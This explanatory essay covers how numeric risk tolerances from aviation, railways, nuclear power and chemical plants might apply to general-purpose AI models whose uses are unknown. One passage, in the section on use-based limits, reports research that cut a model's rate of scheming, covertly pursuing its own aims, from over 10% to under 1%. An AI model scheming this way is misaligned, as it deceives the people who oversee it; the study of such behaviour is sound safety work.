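# Setting numeric risk tolerances for AI models whose downstream uses are unknown

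## What a risk tolerance is and why unknown uses make one hard to set

A risk tolerance is a limit, set in advance, on how likely a harm of a given severity may be before the people running an activity must stop it or make it safer. Some authors call it a risk threshold. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have used numeric tolerances since the 1980s. Whether anyone can set one for a general-purpose AI model is a newer question. Such a model can do many tasks, and other people choose most of them after its release. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write software, answer medical questions and plan holidays, and customers keep finding uses that the developers didn't anticipate.

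The tolerance matters most when a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to release it or hold it back. Both choices carry risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's instructions. If the developer holds the model back, the patients or programmers it would have helped go without that help. Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes the general point in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) that people who "do nothing" are still taking some kind of risk. A model withheld from the public may also still be in use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that companies often use the most advanced systems internally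 first, under rules that outsiders know little about.

The developer also has more than two options. It can keep a model for internal use, sell access to vetted customers, open it to the public through a website or programming interface, or publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. The same model can pose a small risk under one of these release conditions and a large risk under another.

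### Risk, hazard and exposure

The vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. If a chatbot that answers questions about medicines gives ten times the right dose, that answer is a hazard, and harm occurs only if a patient takes that dose. Exposure is how often, and by whom, a system is used where its hazard could cause harm. For the chatbot, that might be the number of patients who ask about doses with no pharmacist at hand.

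According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on exposure, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the simplest case, these three factors multiply. As an invented example, if a chatbot answers a million questions about drug doses a year, gets one in 10,000 wrong, and nobody catches one in 100 of those errors, one patient a year is poisoned. The developer can estimate the error rate in a laboratory, at least for the questions it thinks to test. But the number of questions and the share of errors that nobody catches depend on who is asking and where. If the chatbot moves from a hospital ward to a public website, both may rise a hundredfold even though the model hasn't changed.

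What to call the hazard is partly a matter of convenience. HSE give the example of a store of flammable liquid. Either the store or the liquid could be called the hazard, but HSE choose the store because that points to practical measures, such as storing less. With an AI model, the hazard could be its abilities, a particular answer, or a product that another firm has built on it. People who choose different hazards will want limits on different things, which causes much of the disagreement over AI risk tolerances.

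Many regulators set separate limits for individual risk and societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a particular person, such as a patient who relies on the chatbot. Societal risk is the risk that a single event kills many people, such as an epidemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help. Suppose that, in a population of a million, one activity kills one person every year, while another kills a thousand people at once, on average every thousand years. Each inhabitant faces an individual risk of one in a million a year from either activity, but only the second carries a societal risk.

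A risk tolerance for the chatbot might then be no more than one death a year from wrong doses per million patients who use it. This gives a likelihood, a severity and a population, so somebody could check the estimate against it. A risk score alone does not set a limit. Under one developer's framework, each model gets a score from 1 to 5, before and after safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review that grades developers' safety policies, gives that framework only 10% for defining a tolerance even in words, because the developer never stated which score would be too high.

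The meaning of "tolerable" is contested. ISO/IEC treat tolerable and acceptable risk as synonyms, but HSE distinguishes them. In HSE's framework, society as a whole may be willing to live with a risk for the sake of certain benefits, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, even though some of the people who bear it object. HSE (2025) is moving this framework to web pages and does not intend to change its principles. The distinction suits AI models well because the victims of an attack that a model made easier may never have used the model or agreed to the risk.

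### Limits on compute, on capability and on risk

Many thresholds in AI policy measure something other than risk, such as the computing power used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations before it was revoked in 2025. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes such figures as proxies, and they are rough ones. They are attractive because developers can easily measure training compute and forecast it before training begins. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use them as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination, but never to decide whether a model may be released.

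A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording that the main companies use. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks, for instance, covers a model that automates complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Testers can look for that ability directly and find evidence that an attack is possible, but they can't tell from this how many criminals will get hold of the model, how many will want to use it this way, or how good the victims' defences will be by then.

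A limit on risk itself would cover all of that. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They don't give values for X and Y. They consider this kind of limit the most principled of the three but the hardest to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but they could choose whether to base them on capability or estimated risk.

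Two models with identical test results are treated the same under a capability threshold, even if one serves only fifty vetted laboratories and anyone can download the other for free. Their risks may differ enormously. But a company can apply a capability threshold as soon as it finishes its tests, while applying a risk limit also requires information about the world outside the company.

### The unit of use

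The older industries set each limit per unit of activity, and an engineer couldn't interpret the number without that unit. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. In guidelines that staff of the US nuclear regulator drafted, NRC (1997), the objective for damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

Calculating a failure's average probability per flight hour requires a lot of knowledge about how the aircraft will be used. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, defines this probability as the number of times the failure is expected to occur over the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total number of hours those aircraft are expected to fly. Engineers normally use a shortcut. They calculate the probability of the failure during a typical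 flight of average length, then divide by the flight's duration. This works because aircraft of a given type have a typical flight. The analysis can also assume that the operator will follow approved procedures and maintain the aircraft in the approved way.

It is hard to say what the equivalent of a typical flight would be for a general-purpose model. One user asks for a birthday poem and the next asks for a flaw in a power company's software, so the average risk of the two requests would not describe either one.

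### What is missing when the uses are unknown

The most obvious thing missing is a list of uses. ISO/IEC recommend identifying the likely users, then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then each hazard, and only then estimating the risk. The early steps are hard to carry out for a general-purpose model. Where a supplier gives no instructions, the guide relies on "generally understood patterns of usage", but for a new model those patterns form after the release that the risk estimate was supposed to inform. Misuse is even harder to list, because what a model can do varies with the prompt and the tools connected to it. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

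An incomplete list of scenarios makes it harder to set the limit as well as to estimate the risk. A limit that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, because it covers a smaller share of the total risk. Koessler and colleagues cite American rocket launches, where regulators once set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit about three times as high. Adding up the limits was easy because there were only three scenarios. A developer who does not know how many scenarios there are cannot do the same calculation.

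Developers also lack a count of exposures. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count queries, but it cannot tell from that count which answers someone acted on or what was at stake. Data on where and how people use models are scarce, and Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers often piece them together from surveys and voluntary reports. A developer that publishes the weights loses even the query count. Anterola and colleagues try to make up for the missing data with a multiplier. They estimate the extra harm that AI would cause with public access through a programming interface and set exposure to 1 for that case. They then multiply the estimate by less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly by more than 1 for open weights, which users can copy, retrain and strip of safeguards. The approach is sensible and makes the assumption about exposure visible, but the values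 are the researchers' own guesses for illustration, and they concede that their sources are weakest here.

An aircraft has a known operator, but a general-purpose model may pass through a cloud provider, a firm that retrains it, another that builds it into a product, and a customer before it harms someone. Ziosi and colleagues observe that retraining and reuse blur the distinction between producer and user that risk-management standards rely on. This affects the risk, because ISO/IEC expect more control over hazards in a workplace, where an employer can train people and supply equipment, than in a home. It also affects who should be accountable for the limit. Koessler and colleagues think the case for binding the original developer is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no firm further down the chain could be held accountable.

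Finally, an AI model has no fixed set of possible consequences. The FAA sorts failures into five classes of severity, from no effect on safety to multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A model's harms can include fraud losses, discrimination, a poisoned patient and an epidemic, and no common scale covers them all. Somebody also has to decide which harms count, setting limits in time, space and causation. Koessler and colleagues note that counting only harm within twelve months would fit a company's business year but miss a weapons project that takes several years. American nuclear limits count people within set distances of the plant, but they suspect that no such boundary is possible for a model sold worldwide. They would consider counting harm to users and harm by malicious actors but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI, and they admit that these lines can blur.

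How much these gaps matter depends on the harm. A developer can name the biological-weapon scenario before release, even if it cannot estimate the probability, but it may learn of an unusual misuse in an accounting office only from news reports. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern that a general-purpose technology has too many consequences to foresee as valid, but reply that tort and criminal law have long faced the same difficulty. Courts do not hold people liable for everything they cause, and a regulator could likewise specify which effects count. This reply is more useful for assigning responsibility than for measuring risk. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a "margin of safety" in the threshold for models that may have unexpected properties. This is prudent, but it is hard to know how wide the margin should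 be for something nobody has foreseen.

Aviation has faced a smaller version of this problem. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment, including emergency lighting, from its probability rule because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability of each scenario. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Even an industry well known for its numeric safety limit therefore does without one where it cannot describe the circumstances of use. This precedent applies only partly to AI models whose uses are unknown, because the FAA does know what an emergency light is for.

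There are five main positions on what limit a general-purpose model should meet. One is to set a separate limit for each use, such as a medical chatbot or a coding assistant, even if the same model runs both. Another is to set a fixed ceiling on societal risk, whatever the uses turn out to be. A third is to apply the British duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, under which a developer keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Most leading developers have so far preferred a fourth, capability thresholds, which let them avoid estimating risk directly. The fifth is to judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world without the model or one where rival models are already on sale.

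## The view that a limit belongs to a use and not to a model

People who want a separate limit for each use base their case on how engineers in older industries set theirs. Railway engineers, for example, start with the risk of death they will accept for a passenger and use facts about the service to work back to a failure rate for a door. The result is a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency of a hazard at which the resulting harm stays within the risk tolerance. Because nearly all the inputs are facts about the railway and its passengers, many safety engineers doubt that anyone could calculate such a rate for an AI model on its own.

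### Working back from a death to a door

European railways follow EN 50126, a standard from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards. The standard's second part, *Railway Applications* (2017), divides the work between the railway operator and the supplier. The operator assesses the risk by describing the service, listing the hazards and working out which accidents each could cause. The supplier then looks for the causes of those hazards inside its own equipment and shows that it has controlled them. An older CENELEC technical report, *Railway applications* (2007), defines the boundary between the two jobs as a list of hazards with a tolerable hazard rate for each. The operator needs a tolerable risk to start from, which the older report leaves to national and European law.

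The calculation reverses the multiplication in an ordinary risk estimate, such as the one in Gexcon's *Individual Risk*, a manual for industrial safety software. Engineers fix the tolerable risk and divide:

tolerable hazard rate = tolerable individual risk ÷ (exposure × chance that the hazard becomes an accident × chance that the accident kills)

As an invented example, take a train door that opens by itself while the train is running.

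1. The railway accepts a risk of death of one in a million a year for each passenger, a limit that Koessler and colleagues find in many industries. Ten different hazards on the train could kill someone, so the railway gives the door a tenth of the total, or 10⁻⁷ a year.
2. A regular commuter spends 400 hours a year on the train. Dividing by 400 gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.
3. If the door opens, there is a 1 in 200 chance that the commuter is leaning on it and falls out. Dividing by 1/200 gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.
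4. Half of such falls are fatal. Dividing by 1/2 gives 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The door may therefore open by itself no more than once in ten million hours of running. This limit is fairly relaxed by railway standards. EN 50129, the companion standard for signalling electronics, requires equipment at the strictest safety level to have a tolerable hazard rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or less than once in 100 million hours. *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation* (2013) takes this figure from the standard's table.

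Only the last line of the example is a requirement for the door. The lines above it depend on how long people travel, where they stand and how fast the train goes. CENELEC gives a similar case, a train that moves when it should not. On open track this may cause a collision, and in a station it may make a boarding passenger fall. A supplier who knows only about the brakes can't tell which accident to expect.

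Engineers can often get the exposure figure by counting, for example from a staff rota. In one calculation by IGEM, the British institution of gas engineers, 60 people are near a hazard for four hours a day, ten are there for 17 hours a week, and one is always there, so an average of 12 people are in danger at any moment.

The operator can also meet a limit when the equipment isn't good enough on its own. O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Answers to Examples*, from a handbook on safety-critical systems, includes an exercise in which a process may fail at most once in 10,000 years but fails about once in 20 years. The solution is to add a protection system that fails only two of every 1,000 times it is needed. The installation as a whole then meets its limit, even though the process is no more reliable than before.

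### One model in four uses

The same division works for an AI model if someone supplies the factors. Suppose a model sometimes gives a wrong answer with complete confidence, and society accepts that such errors give each user a one-in-a-million risk of death per year. The table applies the formula to four uses, with values that are invented but not absurd.

| Use | Answers per person per year | Chance that an error causes an accident | Chance that the accident kills | Tolerable error rate |
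|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning holidays | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Questions about household medicines | 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Drug doses on a ward, with a nurse checking | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Adjusting an insulin pump, with nobody checking | 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |

The tolerable error rate for the holiday planner is ten million times the rate for the pump, and one model could serve both. The answer can be useless even if the developer has partial information. If the highest plausible value of each of the three factors is 100 times the lowest, the highest plausible tolerable rate is a million times the lowest.

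A cautious developer might hold a model to the strictest limit that any of its possible uses requires. That would mean withholding a model that is useful for planning travel because it might be unsafe for controlling an insulin pump. Averaging the risk over all users is worse, because the safety of a million travelers does not protect a patient who depends on the pump.

*Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, describes how analysts can deal with unknown exposure near a chemical plant by assuming that somebody is always present at each spot. The individual risk then depends on the place and not on who lives there, and Dutch planners use it for zoning. A developer could similarly assume the worst about every use of a model. But a person can spend at most 8,760 hours a year in one place, while a program can call a model as many times as its owner will pay for. Even at the pump's 100,000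 answers a year, the tolerable error rate would be one in 100 billion if every error killed someone.

### The case for assuring only applications

The use-based view rests mostly on the arithmetic, but the terminology of safety engineering also supports it. Railway standards descend from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems* describes how, under that standard, an engineer starts with a particular piece of equipment that endangers its surroundings and reduces the danger to a tolerable level. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes a safety integrity level, or SIL, as a target for the probability that "a defined safety function" will fail dangerously. A model that has not yet been given a use has no safety function to which such a target could apply.

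The tolerance may also change with the use. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where schools, hospitals or prisons are nearby. A developer who doesn't know the use may therefore lack the tolerance as well as the numbers it is divided by. Under CENELEC's rules, a supplier may take over the operator's risk assessment only if it is competent to consider the whole operational context in detail. The developer of a general-purpose model probably could not meet that condition.

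In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, use these principles to criticize how AI companies handle safety. Their main concern is military use. They argue that a risk threshold comes from how much risk a society will bear "for a specific application". No standard method exists for assuring "general" safety, because the evaluation becomes intractable without an application. They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for a generic vehicle. By the same reasoning, a model's score on puzzles and other general tasks is no evidence that it can safely select military targets.

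Khlaaf and Myers West also think companies work in the wrong order. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Engineers take the target from a risk tolerance that society has already settled, then use the safety case to show that the system meets it. They object that Google DeepMind's framework instead describes setting a target based on a safety case. They say other companies and researchers promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the phrase or giving a probability. They also reject average human performance as a substitute for a threshold, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people.

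This leads to the "weakened" thresholds in the paper's subtitle. No legislature has set tolerances for AI, so companies and safety organisations set their own, and justify lax ones by a supposed arms race with China. The armed forces then adopt systems that ordinary military standards would reject, and become less secure. The paper predicts that the damage will spread, because civilian and military standards influence each other. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, for the principle that experts should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which risks are acceptable.

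Their military examples show that a lot can depend on details no general test would include. An Israeli algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile-phone data, but didn't account for children without phones or phones that were switched off. In the terms of the railway calculation, the exposure figure was wrong, and people could discover this only by examining that use.

Knowing the application can also make a risk analysis possible before any official limit exists. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) analyzes a device that detects obstacles in front of automated freight trains. The railway standards did not yet cover trains with that degree of automation. But the researchers knew what the device was for and that the failure that mattered was missing an obstacle, so they could propose a tolerable hazard rate and test the design against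 it. They expected the eventual official limit to be no stricter than theirs.

Even a large safety improvement in a model is hard to interpret without knowing how the model will be used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The reduction is good in any application, but whether the remaining rate is tolerable depends on whether the model is sorting holiday photographs or running a company's servers.

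A serious weakness of the use-based view is that it needs someone to take responsibility for the application. A hospital or an army can describe its use and answer for the result, but a terrorist who asks a public chatbot for help with a pathogen will do neither. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and is not what safety engineers mean by a hazard. But the nuclear example weakens their position, because governments control proliferation largely at the source, by accounting for enriched uranium regardless of its stated purpose. Their aviation comparison is also weaker than it looks. An aircraft's certificate requires limits on how it is used but not a single known use, so the aircraft may fly for any airline on thousands of routes.

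### Certifying a component on stated assumptions

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, has a procedure for parts that must be ready before anyone knows which car they will go into. It calls such a part a "safety element out of context". For example, a chip company may design a processor years before a carmaker decides whether it will control the brakes or the windscreen wipers. The chip company writes down the job it assumes the chip will do, the safety requirements that job would bring, and what it expects from the rest of the car, such as cutting the power when the chip reports a fault. It then develops and tests the chip on that basis. The carmaker later checks every assumption against the real car. If one doesn't hold, the carmaker has to change the car's design, or somebody has to rework the chip or its safety analysis.

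Railways have a similar arrangement. CENELEC allows a safety case for a "generic product", which the supplier analyses independently of any one application. Separate safety cases cover a class of applications and the specific installation. So the claim that only applications can be assured is too strong. Engineers regularly assure components and rely on someone later in the supply chain to complete the safety argument.

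An AI developer could likewise state, for example, that its model gets no more than one drug dose in 100,000 wrong, for listed medicines and questions in English, provided that a nurse checks each answer. A hospital could compare that figure with the rate its wards can tolerate, much as in the third line of the table. This would spare the developer from having to know every use and the hospital from having to test the model from scratch.

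This works only as far as someone honours the assumptions, which depends on how the model is released. If its customers are a few vetted hospitals, a developer can require the nurse by contract, inspect the wards and cut off anyone who breaks the terms. On a public website it can display a warning. Once it has published the weights, it can't ensure that users see even a warning, because another firm may remove it along with the safeguards. A carmaker has its own legal and commercial reasons to check the list of assumptions, but a person who downloads a model has no such duty, and a criminal will violate the assumptions on purpose.

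Honest customers would have difficulties too. A processor performs the same instructions in any car, but a model's error rate changes with the wording of the question and the tools around it, and a customer who retrains the model in effect has a different component. Developers and customers also need a common scale. Carmakers and their suppliers use the integrity levels in ISO 26262. Feakins and colleagues want to bring these methods to advanced AI, but find no established standards from which a developer could derive its safety requirements. The procedure seems well suited to professional customers in industries that are already regulated. For open-weight models, it gives honest users helpful documentation but does little about other users.

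### Limiting core damage instead of deaths

American nuclear regulation also sets surrogate limits, on events closer to the reactor, so that operators don't have to trace every accident to its victims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals concern people who live near a power station, which Koessler and colleagues note means within one mile for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk. To compare a reactor with these goals directly, analysts would have to follow an accident from a broken pump through the weather and the evacuation to each resident's radiation dose. The best-known surrogate is the objective for core damage, one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Another limits large releases of radioactive material that happen too early for neighbours to evacuate.

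A surrogate is a tolerable hazard rate that already takes the context into account. In an invented example, a reactor just meets the core-damage objective of 10⁻⁴ a year, one core accident in ten leads to a large release, and a large release has a one in 100 chance of killing a given neighbour. The neighbour's risk is then 10⁻⁴ × 1/10 × 1/100, or one in ten million a year. The one in ten depends on the containment building, and the one in 100 on the site and the emergency plan. Since the regulator has a say in all of these, it can be reasonably confident that a limit on core damage also limits deaths.

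For an AI model, the event might be that the safeguards fail and a stranger receives working instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. A limit on such events has an advantage over a limit stated in deaths, because a developer that hosts its own model can look for these failures in tests and usage records and doesn't have to estimate how many people would die.

But the developer has no equivalent of the containment building. Whether the instructions lead to an attack depends on the stranger's skill, the supply of laboratory materials and the state of public health services. The developer controls none of these, and all of them may change during the model's life. If the model is hosted, the developer may at least notice the failure and close the account. If the weights are published, the first failure may happen on a computer the developer doesn't know about, and it can't recall the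 copies. A regulator could compensate by assuming that most failures end in an attack, but the surrogate would then have to be almost as strict as a limit on attacks themselves.

The other difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single part through which most of its harms must pass. A reactor keeps most of its dangerous material in the core, so a limit on core damage covers most of the ways in which it could kill many people. For a model, a surrogate for biological weapons would not cover a fatal error in the insulin pump, and a surrogate for wrong doses would not cover an attack on a power grid. A regulator would need a surrogate for each route to harm, and would have none for the routes that nobody had thought of.

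According to Koessler and colleagues, the American nuclear regulator uses its safety goals for the fairly modest purpose of judging whether plants in general need new requirements. This approach seems better suited to AI than a pass mark for each release. If hosted models kept exceeding a surrogate limit, for example, a regulator could require all hosts to screen certain biological questions without claiming to know how many deaths any one model would cause.

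### Electricity and the choice of effects

Opponents of limits on models often compare models to electricity. A power company doesn't know whether its current is running a kettle or a ventilator, and nobody asks it to keep deaths per kilowatt-hour below a limit. Governments regulate the wiring and the appliances instead. On this view, as Koessler and colleagues report it, developers aren't responsible for preventing downstream harm.

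The comparison with electricity is less favourable to developers than it first appears. Power companies must keep the voltage within set bounds, and kettle makers rely on this. The companies therefore guarantee something about their product without knowing its use, rather like the chip company with its list of assumptions. Unlike an AI model, electricity also adds nothing to the user's knowledge. Someone who wants to culture a pathogen needs power for the incubator, but that power won't help them work out why the last batch failed.

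Koessler and colleagues reply that a regulator can choose which effects count, much as courts do. The regulator would first ask whether the harm would have happened without the model. That test alone would include far too many effects, since a widely used model contributes a little to a vast number of events. The regulator would therefore also consider the type and amount of harm, and whether somebody could intervene effectively later. They call the final choice strategic, and expect it to involve economic, geopolitical and fairness considerations as well as safety.

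This reply removes much of the difficulty with unknown uses. If the regulator counts only mass-casualty attacks, the developer can ignore holiday planning and focus on the routes to such an attack. The insulin pump can remain the responsibility of its manufacturer, which knows the exposure and can add a protective system. The developer still has to estimate how often people would try those routes and how often they would succeed, but these estimates concern only one kind of event, and experts on weapons and public health can help to make them.

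Some harms fall between the two. A patient who takes a wrong dose on the advice of a public chatbot has no hospital or device maker to blame, which strengthens the case for a limit on the developer. But each case kills at most one person, so a regulator that considered only catastrophes would leave out these harms no matter how many patients were affected.

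## A fixed ceiling on societal risk and the F-N curve

A regulator that worries mainly about catastrophes could set a ceiling on a model's total risk across all its uses. The ceiling would limit how often the model may contribute to an event that kills 50 people, or 1,000, or a million. Regulators of chemical plants have used such ceilings for decades, and usually draw them on an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people.

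### From a list of scenarios to a curve

To draw an F-N curve, an analyst lists possible accidents and estimates the frequency and death toll of each. The height of the curve at any N is the sum of the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least N people. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, plot the result on logarithmic scales, which can show frequencies and death tolls that differ by many powers of ten.

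The table gives an invented example of an AI model with only three scenarios.

| Scenario | Deaths (N) | Frequency per year | F(N), N or more deaths per year | Ceiling, 0.01/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a hospital's computers | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.52 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Chemical attack | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Epidemic | 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

The value of F(N) for the chemical attack includes the epidemic, because an epidemic that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 100. The ceiling in the last column is a criterion line, which has the general form

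F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill anyone, and it sets the level of the line. The exponent a sets how steeply the line falls on logarithmic scales. If a is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and if a is 2, they must be 100 times rarer. The TU Delft textbook calls a slope of 1 risk-neutral and a slope of 2 risk-averse.

The curve has to stay under the line at every N. The model in the table passes at 10 and 100 deaths but fails at 10,000, where the frequency is twice the limit. Its developer must halve the risk of an epidemic, and improving hospital security can't substitute for that reduction.

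Jongejan's thesis on Dutch safety policy, *How safe is safe enough?* (2008), reports that most F-N limit lines in use have slopes between 1 and 2. One argument for a steep slope is that 1,000 deaths in one explosion are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, because larger accidents do disproportionate damage to a community's ability to function. A line can also end in a vertical cut-off, which rules out accidents above a certain size however rare they are. HSE accept that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk at any likelihood. But if somebody could conceivably use a model to cause human extinction, a cut-off would amount to a ban on the model, since nobody can show that the probability is zero.

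### Farmer, Canvey Island and the Dutch line

The criterion line goes back to F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert. In the 1960s regulators judged a reactor by a set of accidents its design had to withstand, and Farmer thought this arbitrary. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how Farmer proposed in 1967 to consider a whole spectrum of accidents instead. He drew a curve that limited the probability of an accident according to how much radioactive iodine it released. He bent the curve to require that large releases be rarer still, because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

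Farmer's curve differed from an F-N curve in that it measured iodine instead of deaths and was not cumulative. *On Farmer's Line, Probability Density Functions, and Overall Risk* (Munera and Yadigaroglu, 1986) interprets it as a probability density. Lindell's *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* warns against that reading and treats such curves as boundaries for rejecting particular foreseen risks. An analyst who compares accidents with a boundary one at a time can split an accident into ten variants and pass each of them, whereas a cumulative curve adds the variants back together.

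The British anchor is a single point. HSE regard an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live around a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers decided the remaining risk was just tolerable. The anchor is therefore a political judgement about one place, and HSE say it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

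HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the anchor into a line with a slope of 1. The guidance, written for inspectors of sites where a major accident could happen, noted that Britain had adopted no other criterion for societal risk. HSE had come to doubt the value of building extra aversion to large accidents into the formula, and preferred to guide decisions by the expected number of deaths. It encouraged cheap measures against purely societal risks but did not force operators to reduce them, so the British ceiling has been less strict than its number suggests.

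The Dutch line for industrial sites has C = 10⁻³ and a = 2. It allows an accident with 50 or more deaths at one site no more than once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter than the British anchor. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* reports that regulators' upper limits around the world differ by a factor of over 100, and questions the Dutch line because it is so restrictive. Dutch authorities can still accept a plant above the line if they justify the decision, and they must also justify accepting a plant below it.

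A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences worked out how to derive such a line from a national limit. It capped the expected number of deaths a year plus three standard deviations at 100β, where β is a policy factor that is lower for risks people don't choose and don't benefit from. The standard deviation penalises rare, large accidents. Dividing the national limit among a number of independent sites gives a line with a slope of 2 for each site and

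C = (100β / (3 × √number of sites))²

With β = 0.03 and 1,000 sites, C is 10⁻³, as in the Dutch line for industry. TU Delft's example for flood-prone areas uses β = 0.1 and 100 sites, which makes C about 0.11, over 100 times more lenient. Jongejan points out that Dutch policy is also inconsistent in how it weights deaths. The industrial line gives deaths in large accidents extra weight, but the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences weight every death equally, however many people die at once.

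### Extending the British anchor

Anyone who extends the British anchor to larger disasters has to choose a slope. If a = 1, C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. If a = 2, C is 50² × 1/5,000, or 0.5. The table shows the highest permitted yearly frequency under each slope for disasters up to the death of everyone alive, with the Dutch line for comparison.

| Deaths in one event | British anchor, a = 1 | British anchor, a = 2 | Dutch line |
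|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 10⁸ | 5 in 10¹³ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 10¹² | about 8 in 10²¹ | about 2 in 10²³ |

Both British lines pass through the Canvey Island point, so Canvey Island gives no reason to prefer one slope over the other. But the yearly frequencies the lines allow differ by a factor of 20,000 at a million deaths and by a factor of 160 million at eight billion. Suppose a developer could show that its model adds a one-in-ten-billion yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. The model would pass with a slope of 1, because the added risk would be a hundredth of the limit, but fail with a slope of 2, because the risk would be 200 times the limit.

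The slope also determines how much of the permitted harm may come from catastrophes. An activity that followed the British line, with its slope of 1, would kill an average of 0.023 people a year in accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths, and just as many in accidents with one million to ten million deaths. With a line of slope 2 that crosses the British line at 50 deaths, the averages would be 0.009 and less than a millionth, but the limit on accidents with fewer than 50 deaths would be more lenient. A regulator that steepens the line to protect against catastrophes must also lower C to avoid relaxing the limit on small accidents. The Dutch line is lower than the British one at every size.

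Even the gentler slope produces limits that are hard to take literally. A limit of about one in 10¹² a year, or more exactly one in 800 billion, means an average of one event in a period nearly 60 times the age of the universe.

### The case for stating a tolerance first

The fullest proposal for a ceiling on AI risk comes from SaferAI, which also rates developers' risk management. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say developers should state a risk tolerance before the final training run and derive their safeguards from it. They prefer to express the tolerance as probability times severity per year. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a description of the harm with a numerical probability. Their example is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

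The developer then models the steps that could lead to the harm and uses this risk model to pair each capability threshold with a minimum strength of safeguards. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the capability and the safeguards determines the third. In a fictional example, an AI model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer cannot reach that level, it must pause development. Campos and colleagues expect developers to stay within the tolerance mostly by limiting capabilities, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks.

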